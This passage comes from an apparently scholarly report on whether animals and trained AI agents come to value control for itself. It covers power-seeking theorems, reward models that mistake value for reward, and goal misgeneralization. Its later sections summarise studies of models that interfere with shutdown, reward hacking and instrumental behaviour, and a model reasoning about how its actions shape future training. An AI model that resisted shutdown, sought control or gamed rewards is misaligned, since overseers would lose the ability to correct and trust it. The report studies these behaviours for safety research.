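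Early experience also affects contrafreeloading. *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats* (Coburn, 1976) compared rats raised in bare cages with rats raised in cages full of ladders and tunnels. The rats from bare cages were the ones that preferred to press for their food. A simple caching account would predict the opposite, because the other rats had presumably had more chances to make things happen and so might value control more.

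There were only eight rats, however, and those from the enriched cages never learned to use the lever, since they did not press it even when the free food was gone. They could hardly have preferred earning food if they didn't know how. The rats from bare cages may have been more active in the new chamber and so discovered the lever sooner.

### Mice that undo changes and monkeys that choose the order

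J. Lee Kavanau's *Behavior of Captive White-Footed Mice* (1967) describes mice that could control the lights in their enclosure and a motorised running wheel. They often started the wheel themselves, but if Kavanau started it, they turned it off. If he brightened the lights, they dimmed them, and if he dimmed the lights, they turned them up again, even to a level they usually avoided.

The mice accepted the same wheel and light conditions when they had produced them, so they were clearly not responding only to the wheel or the light. They may have been trying to keep control, but they may also have been alarmed by a sudden change and tried to reverse it. Timing is enough to explain the wheel result, because an animal starts a wheel when it wants to run, and Kavanau could not know when that was. A warning signal before each imposed change would show how much of the resistance came from surprise.

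Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, describe a cleaner test of preference by Perdue and colleagues (2014). Before doing a set of computer tasks, capuchin monkeys picked one of two icons. One icon let them choose the order of the tasks, and the other let the computer set it. The monkeys preferred to choose, even when the computer used an order that the same monkey had chosen before, so the preference did not depend on avoiding orders they generally disliked.

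Copying an old order does not make the two options exactly equal, because a monkey that wanted the easy task first yesterday may be tired of it today, and choosing lets it follow its current wishes. A stronger version would ask the monkey to pick an order for today and then sometimes have the computer impose that order. But the monkey would already have chosen by then, so it is difficult to completely remove the advantage of following current wishes without also removing choice.

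In a later experiment by Perdue and Brown, capuchins chose between two icons that gave the same average reward but carried different risks. Each time they picked one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared. The monkeys occasionally picked the icon they liked less, which restored it to full size. Like the people in Shin and Ariely's door game, they may have valued the option or just disliked seeing it disappear.

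The experiments do not establish Englund and Cronin's conclusion that choice is a primary reinforcer, meaning that it is rewarding without any learning. Monkeys in computer experiments have usually chosen icons and received food for it many times. Voss and Homzie's rats and Catania's pigeons also had a history of rewarded choices, so a cached value could explain the preference for choice in all three species.

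### What a decisive rearing experiment would measure

A better experiment would combine controlled rearing with a direct test of preference. One group of animals would grow up with levers that deliver food and treats, and a yoked group would receive the same things at the same times without controlling them. A third group would have levers that change something harmless, such as the colour of a light, while food arrives regardless. If only the first group later preferred control, past reward would explain the preference better than familiarity with working levers would.

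The test would use two new compartments and a new action, so that the animals could not just repeat what they had learned. In one compartment, an animal would turn on a brief sound by poking its nose into a hole. In the other, the same sounds would play at times recorded from that animal's earlier session, with a warning signal before each sound so that the animal could predict it. The experimenter would let the animals learn about both compartments, then open the doors and record which compartment each animal entered and how hard it would push to get in.

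After the first choices, the test would continue for many sessions in which control brought no extra reward. The table gives the simplest predictions, which assume a constant bonus.

| Source of the preference | Animals reared with useful control, first tests | Yoked animals, first tests | Both groups after many sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value from experience | They prefer control | They show little preference | The preference fades |
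| High inborn starting value | They prefer control | They prefer control, unless rearing has already worn the value down | The preference fades |
| Intrinsic bonus | They prefer control | They prefer control, perhaps less strongly | The preference stays |

If only animals reared with useful control showed the preference, that would support caching but not prove it. Animals raised without control may be slow to notice that they have it, like the newborns who had trouble learning to control the singing. The experimenter would need to check that they poke the hole more when it works, or look towards the loudspeaker just after poking it. Deprivation might also damage an inborn liking for control, much as growing up in the dark damages sight.

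A lasting preference for control in yoked animals would be harder to attribute to past rewards. Even a yoked monkey can walk to its food dish or climb onto a companion, so it would still have some history of control, which could support a weak cached value. But that value should be smaller than in animals with working levers, and it should shrink as the test goes on. The experiment would need about 17 animals per group, housed so that each one controls its own lever, to detect a difference of one standard deviation with 80% power.

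## How training could make an AI agent value control

The developers of an AI agent decide which of its actions earn reward, so they know its reward history far better than anyone can know a monkey's. They rarely mean to reward control, but an agent could still finish training with a preference for it, either because control helped it earn other rewards or because the developers unintentionally rewarded control itself.

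### Why control helps with most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They start from a state's optimal value, which is the most total reward an agent could expect from there if it acted perfectly. That depends on what the agent finds rewarding, so they average it over many reward functions:

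POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the optimal value of state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor at the front turns the total into an amount per step.

Suppose one agent has been shut down and can never leave that state. A second agent is still running, and can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agents know the numbers. The first agent gets 0.5 a step on average. The second settles in the state with the higher reward, which averages about 0.67. With γ at 0.9, the average optimal values are 5 and 6.5, and the formula gives powers of 0.5 and 0.67.

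Power and instrumental divergence rise together in simple cases like the following one. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers, which sends it to one of two states, where it must stay. If each lever always leads to a different state, the divergence is 1 bit and the agent's power is 0.67. If each lever leads to its own state only 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.28 bits and the power is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.6. If the levers make no difference, the power is 0.5.

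The theorems hold even if rewards are not random. Suppose an agent can go left to a single final state, or go right and choose between two. The rewards are 3, 1 and 0, and there are six ways to assign them to the three states. Going left is best in only two of the six, those where the left state gets the 3. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for suitable environments: if one action offers a copy of everything another offers, and perhaps more, it is best under at least as many assignments of the same rewards.

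An agent that kept its options open for this reason would be planning, like the agent that valued working levers because how much it wanted food and water would change. The theorems therefore explain why control is useful, but that alone is not a reason to expect an agent to want control when it serves no purpose.

### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues cover only perfect agents in finite environments, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards instead of picking them at random. Turner and Tadepalli later showed that many imperfect ways of making decisions also tend to lead agents to seek power, provided that changing an agent's goals can redirect its choices.

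Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every goal that would have produced an agent's behaviour during training, and assume that the agent ends up with one of these at random. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. The rewards there had no effect on training, so swapping them around gives another goal that fits the training just as well. If the agent is patient and can reach n states that it could keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% when n is nine.

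The proof requires that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Picking a goal at random also means that what the agent learned about familiar states has no bearing on unfamiliar ones. Neural networks usually generalize from one to the other, so the true proportion could be much higher or lower.

Thorstad's main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is similar. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady or rob her does not become more dangerous because many other crimes are possible. Thorstad also imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the agent's environment, a large network of states in which it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than anywhere else, so the logic of the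 theorems implies that most agents should go in and stay. If a sensible agent would instead see that all those states are much the same, counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

The Dreamland objection is weaker against a preference that an agent learns from reward. Extra ways of counting sheep would have brought no reward, so the agent would have had no reason to learn to value them.

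*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus others, no rational agent does worse by taking it, and some do better. Staying alive usually puts an agent in such a position, because it could nearly always get the same result as a dead agent by doing nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which ones agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

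The proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome always succeeds in the first position, but only 5/6 of the time in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome gets it 1/3 of the time in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Extending Liljeholm's formula to four actions gives the first position a divergence of 0.42 bits and the second 0.21, so the agent that wants just one outcome would prefer the position with less control by that measure.

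Tarsney adds that the ranking problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which almost any goal would favour.

### How usefulness could become a learned value

Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of tasks, each with new random rewards. Some tasks start in a room where the agent can choose between two final states, and others start in a room that leads to only one. The temporal-difference update moves each room's stored value towards the average reward the agent gets after starting there. Ignoring discounting, the values settle at about 0.67 for the first room and 0.5 for the second.

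If the agent is then given a task in which every final state gives a reward of 0.5, it may still value the room with the choice 0.17 more than the other room. It would have a free-choice premium for the same reason as the child who learned to value being allowed to choose. This goes beyond the power theorems, which don't cover what an agent stores while it learns.

The premium depends on how the agent generalizes. An agent that knew each task's payoffs in advance and kept a separate value for every task would have no premium here. A neural network is more likely to estimate value from features that many tasks share, possibly including the number of available options. For example, if half of the training tasks had equal payoffs and the network could not recognise them, it would learn a premium of about 0.08 for every task. If it could recognise them, it would have no premium where control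 was useless.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue more generally that an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Their example is acquiring resources, which many real tasks require. Having options is a similar case. But Tarsney's two positions suggest that control may not be a single thing for an agent to value. Training on tasks with one right answer would favour the power to make a particular outcome likely, while training on tasks with one disaster to avoid would favour the power to rule an outcome out.

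### Which part of a trained agent remains

Many training methods separate the reward signal, the critic and the policy. The reward signal scores what the agent does. The critic is a learned estimate of value, the V in the temporal-difference update. The policy assigns a probability to each action in the agent's current situation, and it alone determines what the agent does. The training program adjusts the policy to make an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turned out worse.

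Developers often discard the critic after training because the agent can act without it, and they usually stop giving rewards too. Some methods for training language models use no critic and instead compare each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same question. Training could therefore produce a policy that tends to choose control even if a cached value for control existed only during training, or never existed as a separate number.

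The policy may keep some of what the critic learned. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues explain in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that the policy and critic can have separate networks or share one, and that sharing lets each use features the other has learned. If the critic had learned to detect open options, the part of a shared network that does this could remain after the critic is removed. Agents that act directly on stored action values, like Ana and Ben, keep the values themselves.

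The strength of a policy's preference also need not match the size of the value gap that produced it. With a gap of 0.17 and λ at 0.2, an agent that follows the softmax rule picks the room with the choice 70% of the time, however long it trains. A policy-gradient method adjusts the action probabilities directly to increase expected reward, and in its plain form it keeps raising the probability of the higher-valued action for as long as there is a gap. An agent that starts at 50% and follows the average update with a step size of 1 reaches 95% after about 150 updates and 99% after about 650. A penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, which is common in language-model training, would stop the rise earlier. An observer who doesn't know these details cannot infer a value from the agent's choices the way the observer in the casino lobby did.

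### Why frozen weights keep an old preference

Developers usually freeze a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before they release it. The gambler's outdated premium faded as she kept visiting the casino, but a frozen agent that started each visit with no memory of earlier ones would have the same preference on its thousandth visit as on its first. A preference that persists without reward is therefore evidence against a cached value in an animal but not in a frozen agent, because nothing could have corrected the agent's preference.

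Ngo and colleagues treat training and release as separate phases for simplicity, but some systems keep learning after release. A language model can also adapt to its input without changing its weights. Ngo and colleagues cite researchers who examined the inner workings of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and found that some run a simple learning procedure on their input. A model could therefore lose its preference for useless options during a long conversation and start the next conversation with that preference restored. If it kept notes, the change might carry over.

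Developers can also retrain the agent, but this will remove the preference only if the new training includes situations where control doesn't increase reward or even reduces it. Training on more tasks where control increases reward would strengthen the preference.

### Whether a fixed disposition counts as valuing control

A frozen policy that receives no reward and has no critic has neither an intrinsic bonus nor a cached value in the literal sense, so one could argue that it only has a habit. It might choose the menu with more buttons because training reinforced such clicks, even if nothing inside it represents control. Any agent with limited time also needs rules of thumb instead of working out every choice afresh, so acting without deliberation does not necessarily show that it values the result for itself, just as a programmer who makes backups automatically does not necessarily value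 backups for themselves.

On the other hand, the policy would keep giving up reward for control forever, as we would expect of an agent that valued control for itself. It also no longer depends on the rewards that produced it. Allport claimed the same of a sailor's longing for the sea but could not show it.

The policy may also plan towards a goal rather than act only from habit. Ngo and colleagues say a policy does this if it consistently picks actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. Some agents, such as PlaNet (2018), plan explicitly. PlaNet learns to predict both what will happen and how rewarding it will be, then uses these predictions to compare possible plans. It still uses its learned reward estimate when it acts, so if that estimate gave extra reward for control, the agent would have something very like an intrinsic bonus.

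It seems reasonable to say that a policy values control for itself if it finds new ways to get control and still seeks it when it can tell that control is useless. A policy that only repeats old actions has a habit, and if it stops seeking control once it can tell that control is useless, it was using control as a means to something else.

### When a reward model mistakes value for reward

The reward can also favour control directly. Developers often cannot write a formula for what they want, so they train a reward model on people's choices between examples of behaviour and use its scores as the reward. But someone may choose vegetables over ice cream because they enjoy vegetables or only because they want to be healthy. A reward model that does not distinguish these reasons will treat a means as an end, so it could reward control for its own sake when people chose it only as a way to get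 something else.

Marklund and colleagues define this error precisely. Let r be the person's true reward and V* the value of each state, here meaning how much more reward it leads to over time than the long-run average. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k allow for differences of scale and starting point, which do not affect preferences between policies. β is the degree of conflation, and at 1 the learned reward is simply the value.

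Their example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and a large value M at the terminal goal. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise stays put. At the instrumental goal, it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to stay at the instrumental goal and get −1 on every step.

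Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that keeps moving spends 98% of its time in the common state and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97, per step. The table gives the value of each state, counting the common state as 0, and the learned reward when β is 0.05.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
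| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The learned reward for the terminal goal is nearly correct. But an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 3.90 on every step, while one that keeps moving averages 1.02. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays, and the person gets the worst possible result. With these numbers, conflation above about 2% is enough to cause this.

Theorem 1 generalizes the example. However small the minimum degree of conflation is, the agent ends up with a reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Under these conditions, the terminal goal is very rewarding but hard to revisit, and the instrumental goal is unrewarding but easy to stay in.

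Theorem 2 describes one way conflation can arise. People compare pairs of single steps from the same state, and their choices depend on the value of the state where each step ends. The reward model is trained as if their choices depended only on reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, it learns the value exactly, apart from a constant, so β is 1. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

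An agent trained on a reward learned from single steps does as badly as possible in the three-state example whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²) (Theorem 3). This threshold is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

Unlimited data is a strong assumption, because people following this model would prefer the instrumental goal to the common state so consistently that no real dataset could reveal a gap as large as 97. But the result does not depend on such a large gap. If the reward model correctly learned that the terminal goal was worth 1.97 more than the instrumental goal, a gap of 0.02 between the instrumental goal and the common state would still make the agent stay.

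Unlike potential-based shaping, the learned reward in this example adds a state's value at every step and never subtracts it later, so it works like the gambler's plain bonus.

Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict for real reward models, but they describe a similar failure from a 2018 experiment. An agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model had learned to reward the agent for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

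### What a reward model might record about control

Marklund and colleagues write about instrumental goals in general, so applying their argument to control is an inference, but it fits fairly well. Having options brings no reward in itself, people value options for what they may bring, and an agent can often keep them open for a long time. Someone judging travel assistants might prefer one that holds seats on two flights, because the traveller's plans may change. If the reward model rewards open bookings in themselves, an agent trained on it might hold both seats and never choose one.

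In that case the agent would receive an intrinsic bonus for control during training, even though the person who judged the assistants wanted control only as a means. The agent with random payoffs never received such a bonus, so more training on tasks where options were useless would correct it. The same training would not correct this agent unless the developers also fixed the reward model.

The opposite error is also possible. If people are alarmed by an assistant that asks for more access than it needs, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize control.

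The three-state example only partly applies to language models, because a reward model usually scores a whole answer once, so a language model cannot collect the same reward on every step by waiting. Conflation would more likely produce a general preference for answers that leave options open. Rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, contain no human guess about the future, so this kind of conflation does not arise. The agent could still learn to value control if control helped it pass those checks.

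### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

The comparison with animals holds best for an agent that starts with no preferences and learns by acting in many environments. Like a young rat with a working lever, it learns that some situations let it get what it needs, and it may come to prefer similar situations.

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that such models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. Since most people like to choose, a model could reproduce this preference even if control had never brought it any reward. Imitation would then be a third possible source of the preference, besides an intrinsic bonus and a value cached from the model's own rewards. An animal raised alone could not acquire the preference this way.

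Language models also know a lot about when control is useful. Thorstad argues that they are therefore unlikely to repeat the mistakes of small agents, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would do the same, it gave sensible answers. Ngo and colleagues had already argued that understanding what developers want does not make a model adopt it, because training favours whatever scores well. A model's answer about what it would do is also weak evidence of how it acts in a long task. Still, a model that can recognise when control is useless has a way to avoid wanting it, unlike an agent that relies on a simple cached value.

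According to Ngo and colleagues, a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and co-authors found that language models expressed more desire to acquire resources and keep their goals when they were larger and when they had more training on human feedback. The effect of feedback suggests that reward added something to what the models had learned by imitating text. They may have learned to value resources, or only to give the kind of answer that people had rated highly.

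## Testing whether a trained AI agent values control for itself

Researchers can train two copies of an AI agent from the same starting weights and on the same tasks, changing only whether having options goes along with reward. They can then freeze both copies and test them thousands of times without the tests changing either one. Studies of children can't be controlled this closely, because researchers can't raise the same child once in a home where choosing brings rewards and again in a home where it doesn't.

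Researchers also know what reward the agent was trained on. If it included no intrinsic bonus for control, the agent's preference for control cannot come from one. But a reward model may contain a hidden bonus because it treats a means as an end, as Marklund and colleagues warn. Some training methods also add a reward for varied behaviour, to keep the agent exploring. One common form of this reward, with a weight of 0.1, makes a room with two equally good buttons worth 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, more than a room with one. Researchers who want agents with no intrinsic bonus have to leave this reward out.

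### A protocol with matched agents

No published study seems to have tested a preference for control in this way, so this design is a proposal. Each task starts in a lobby with two doors. One door leads to a room with two buttons that lead to different final states, and the other leads to a room with one button. In some tasks, one of the rooms is a decoy with two buttons that lead to the same final state. The decoy's instrumental divergence is zero, so an agent that likes it is attracted to buttons rather than control. A map in the lobby shows where every button leads, but the agent sees the payoffs only after entering a room. The training program sometimes picks the door for the agent, so that every agent keeps experiencing all the rooms.

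The first group of agents trains where options are useful. Every final state gives a random reward between 0 and 1. The room with a real choice yields about 0.67 on average, because the agent can pick the better button, and the other rooms yield 0.5. For the second group, the single button and the decoy each give the higher of two random numbers, so every room yields about 0.67 and having options no longer comes with extra reward. The third group gets the same rewards as the second, plus a bonus of 0.17 for entering the room with a real choice, to show how agents behave when they are known to have an intrinsic bonus.

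All three groups also practise with payoffs posted in the lobby, but only when both doors lead to the same kind of room, so they learn to read the signs without learning anything about the value of options.

The researchers then freeze the weights and post a payoff of 0.5 for every final state. An agent that works out what options are worth should now be indifferent. In a harder version, the posted payoff in the room with a choice is only 0.4, so the agent gets 0.1 less by entering it. The researchers can lower that payoff further to measure how much the agent will give up to enter the room. Another test replaces the buttons with something new, such as two carts, one that the agent can steer and one that follows a fixed track. An agent that has only learned to like rooms with two buttons would have no reason to prefer the cart it can steer.

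Finally, the researchers retrain all the agents with every final state paying 0.5.

| What options brought in training | Frozen agents, equal payoffs posted | After retraining with equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward | They prefer the choice if they learned to value options in general, and are indifferent if they go by the posted payoffs | Any preference fades |
| Nothing extra | They are indifferent | They stay indifferent |
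| A bonus | They prefer the choice | The preference lasts if the bonus continues and fades if the researchers remove it |

The first and third groups may behave identically while frozen, so telling them apart requires retraining. The test in the last row, removing the bonus, is not possible with an animal because its reward signals arise in its own brain.

### Keys and chests

The nearest existing result comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by walking over it. Reaching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. The agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth a reward, and always going for the next key was a good strategy.

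The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this earned nothing extra and delayed the remaining reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach keys it already had, which were shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

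This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent in a new setting competently pursues something that only accompanied its goal in training. The reward function gave nothing for collecting keys, so an intrinsic bonus cannot explain the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests.

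However, keys are only a partial stand-in for control. A first key gives the agent some control, because reaching a chest now changes what happens next. But a key is also a resource the agent uses up and a visible object with a particular shape. The agent pursued even the keys in the display, though reaching them would not have let it do anything new. This suggests that it had learned to approach things that look like keys. An agent could have this habit without any general preference for situations in which its actions matter.

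The experiment also lacked a matched group that trained with plenty of keys, and the researchers did not retrain the agent with surplus keys to see whether the habit faded. Adding such groups would not require very much computing. Each agent took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so training 17 agents in each of three groups would take about 1,500 processor hours.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or is merely incompetent. They compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely the path would be if it were following simple reflexes. In a small grid world, a path that headed straight for the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it cannot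 show whether the agent values the apparent goal for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### How much contrary experience an agent needs

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the task and varied the share of training mazes with surplus keys. Most mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either case. Standard training kept producing agents that collected too many keys until about 10% of the mazes had a surplus. The threshold depends on the task. In a game used by Langosco and colleagues, agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to a coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

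A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why rare exceptions may not be enough to train away a wrong goal. Suppose training stops when an agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.01 of the best possible. If no more than 1% of tasks penalise the wrong goal, an agent can fail all of them and still reach that average. A preference for control could be even harder to train away, because it usually lowers the score less than complete failure does. An agent that gives up 0.1 for useless options in 2% of its tasks loses only 0.002 on average.

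One remedy is to give the agent more practice on the tasks where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the keys task, this worked well when the researchers calculated the best score exactly. When they estimated it from the agent's own best attempts, one version did worse than standard training. Chests were scarce in the mazes with surplus keys, so the agent was unlikely to get a high score there by chance, and the estimates could be too low.

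Retraining an agent on something unrelated is unlikely to help. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They then trained 96 of the agents on a second goal. When these agents later chose between pairs of objects, they still favoured features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them.

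In a simplified version of the model that Brown and Young use to predict these choices, training adjusts only the values of the current goal's features, until they add up to a fixed total. If the total is 4, an agent trained on red crosses values red at 2 and crosses at 2. Training it next on black diamonds leaves both values unchanged. Training it next on red diamonds instead raises red to 3 and diamonds to only 1, because red already supplies half the total.

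If control works like these features, an agent will keep valuing it after any amount of new training that doesn't involve control. The last stage of the protocol therefore puts agents in rooms with and without a choice, where both kinds of room give the same reward. However, Brown and Young varied only colours and shapes, and trained just one agent on each sequence of goals.

### A matched experiment on language models

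A recent experiment on language models used all the main steps of the protocol, but it studied the position of an answer rather than control. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems. The correct answer was always option A for some copies of each model and in a random position for the others. The problems and answers were otherwise identical, and both sets of copies earned reward for correct answers and for using the required format.

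They then tested all the copies on new problems with the answers in random positions. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, solved 82% of the problems if they had trained with random positions. Those that had trained with the answer always at A solved 31% and picked A 94% of the time. Some larger models kept solving the problems and hardly picked up the habit of picking A.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, copies of the even smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B picked A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for copies trained with random positions. Mishra and colleagues then retrained the affected copies with random positions. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen copies still picked A about 84% of the time on other subjects. A preference for control could likewise disappear from the retraining tasks but remain elsewhere, so researchers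 should repeat the tests in new settings after retraining.

The same design could test control in a language model that books travel. The researchers would train two copies of the model on travellers whose plans change equally often. For one copy, the changes would be frequent enough that refundable tickets earned more reward on average. For the other, refundable tickets would cost enough more to cancel that advantage. The researchers would then give both copies a traveller whose plans are certain, and offer refundable and non-refundable tickets first at the same price and then with the refundable one costing more.

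### Instrumental behaviour at different stages of training

Most of the evidence on language models concerns instrumental goals, such as getting resources or staying in operation, which are useful for many ends. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks, to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue such goals. Another model classifies each answer by whether it contains instrumental behaviour.

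*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gave these tasks to versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at 16 points in its training. The model gave instrumental answers on 25% of tasks after training on example answers, and on 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The share rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, it fell from 36% after the first stage to 22% at the end.

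More reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce more instrumental behaviour. We would expect this from a cached value if control did little to earn the reward, and a correct answer to a maths problem rarely requires extra resources or access. But the stages differed in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of control's usefulness. The peak is also uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point, compared with 88% at the end. And the model may have become less likely to write such answers without valuing control any less. Alparslan and colleagues say that their scores do not establish what goals the model has.

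Instructions can have a much larger effect than training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of each task. One version encouraged models to preserve their ability to act, and the other required openness and obedience to human overrides. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions gave instrumental answers 82% of the time with the encouraging version and 3% with the restrictive one. The gap was smaller for a version of the model without that training, at 60% and 25%. A rate measured with one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to how much a model values anything. The experiment also had no neutral version, so it does not show what the models would do without either instruction.

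### Resisting shutdown or finishing the task

The sharpest dispute is over models that resist shutdown. A model can't control anything once it is shut down, so resisting shutdown can be a way to keep control. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it. They might value staying in operation or might just have been trying to finish the maths.

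Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test in which researchers changed the instructions to tell these explanations apart. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 1,000 attempts with each version of the instructions.

| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
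| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The request to shut down comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

Two OpenAI models also complied every time in the last three situations, in 500 attempts each. The last situation is the most like a revaluation test, because staying in operation no longer helps with the maths. If the models had strongly valued staying in operation for itself, or had a strong cached value for it, some should have kept resisting. The resistance therefore looks like planning to finish a task.

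But all three models were also following a request to shut down, and a wish to follow instructions could outweigh a mild preference for staying in operation. Google DeepMind allows for this possibility. Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and in Google DeepMind's tests, Palisade's wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. Gemini may also have treated the situation as a puzzle. In a third of the cases where it did not comply immediately, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When it had been told in advance to allow shutdown, the share rose to 89%.

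In the discussion below the post, a critic objected that ambiguity is the wrong explanation. The critic argued that the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them reach their goal, which is the reasoning that worries people, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed it. A defender of the post replied that such reasoning about one task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that reasoning about the task is enough to explain the results. Both describe what this report calls planning, and neither claims that the experiment found a preference for staying in operation that persists even when it is useless.

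*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is similarly sceptical, arguing that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance in some situations shows that future systems will resist when the result would be catastrophic.

To test for a mild preference, researchers should not tell the model which option to choose. Once it has finished all its work, they could let it either end the session or leave it open, with neither choice affecting how anyone judges the work. They would need to vary which choice is the default, since a model might leave a session open only because that takes no action.

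### A model that reasons about its own training

Some models reason about more distant consequences. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without any prompting, that developers might train future models on its actions. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing routine tests for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. For example, when deciding what to do, the model took into account that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

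This is explicit instrumental reasoning, because the model identifies a future result and a way to influence it. A cached preference for control would not require the model to think about any such result. If GLM-5.3 became convinced that nobody would train on its actions, this reason for acting should disappear at once, whereas a cached preference should remain until further training changed it.

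But the reasoning may itself be partly a habit. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. If such reasoning often led to reward, the model might continue it even when its actions could not affect any future model.

### What statements, visible reasoning and probes can show

Asking a model whether it likes having options mainly shows what it has learned to say, perhaps from human text. Its answers are more useful for checking what it understands. If a model that books travel can correctly explain that a refundable ticket is useless to a traveller with fixed plans, but still pays extra for one, it is not doing so out of ignorance.

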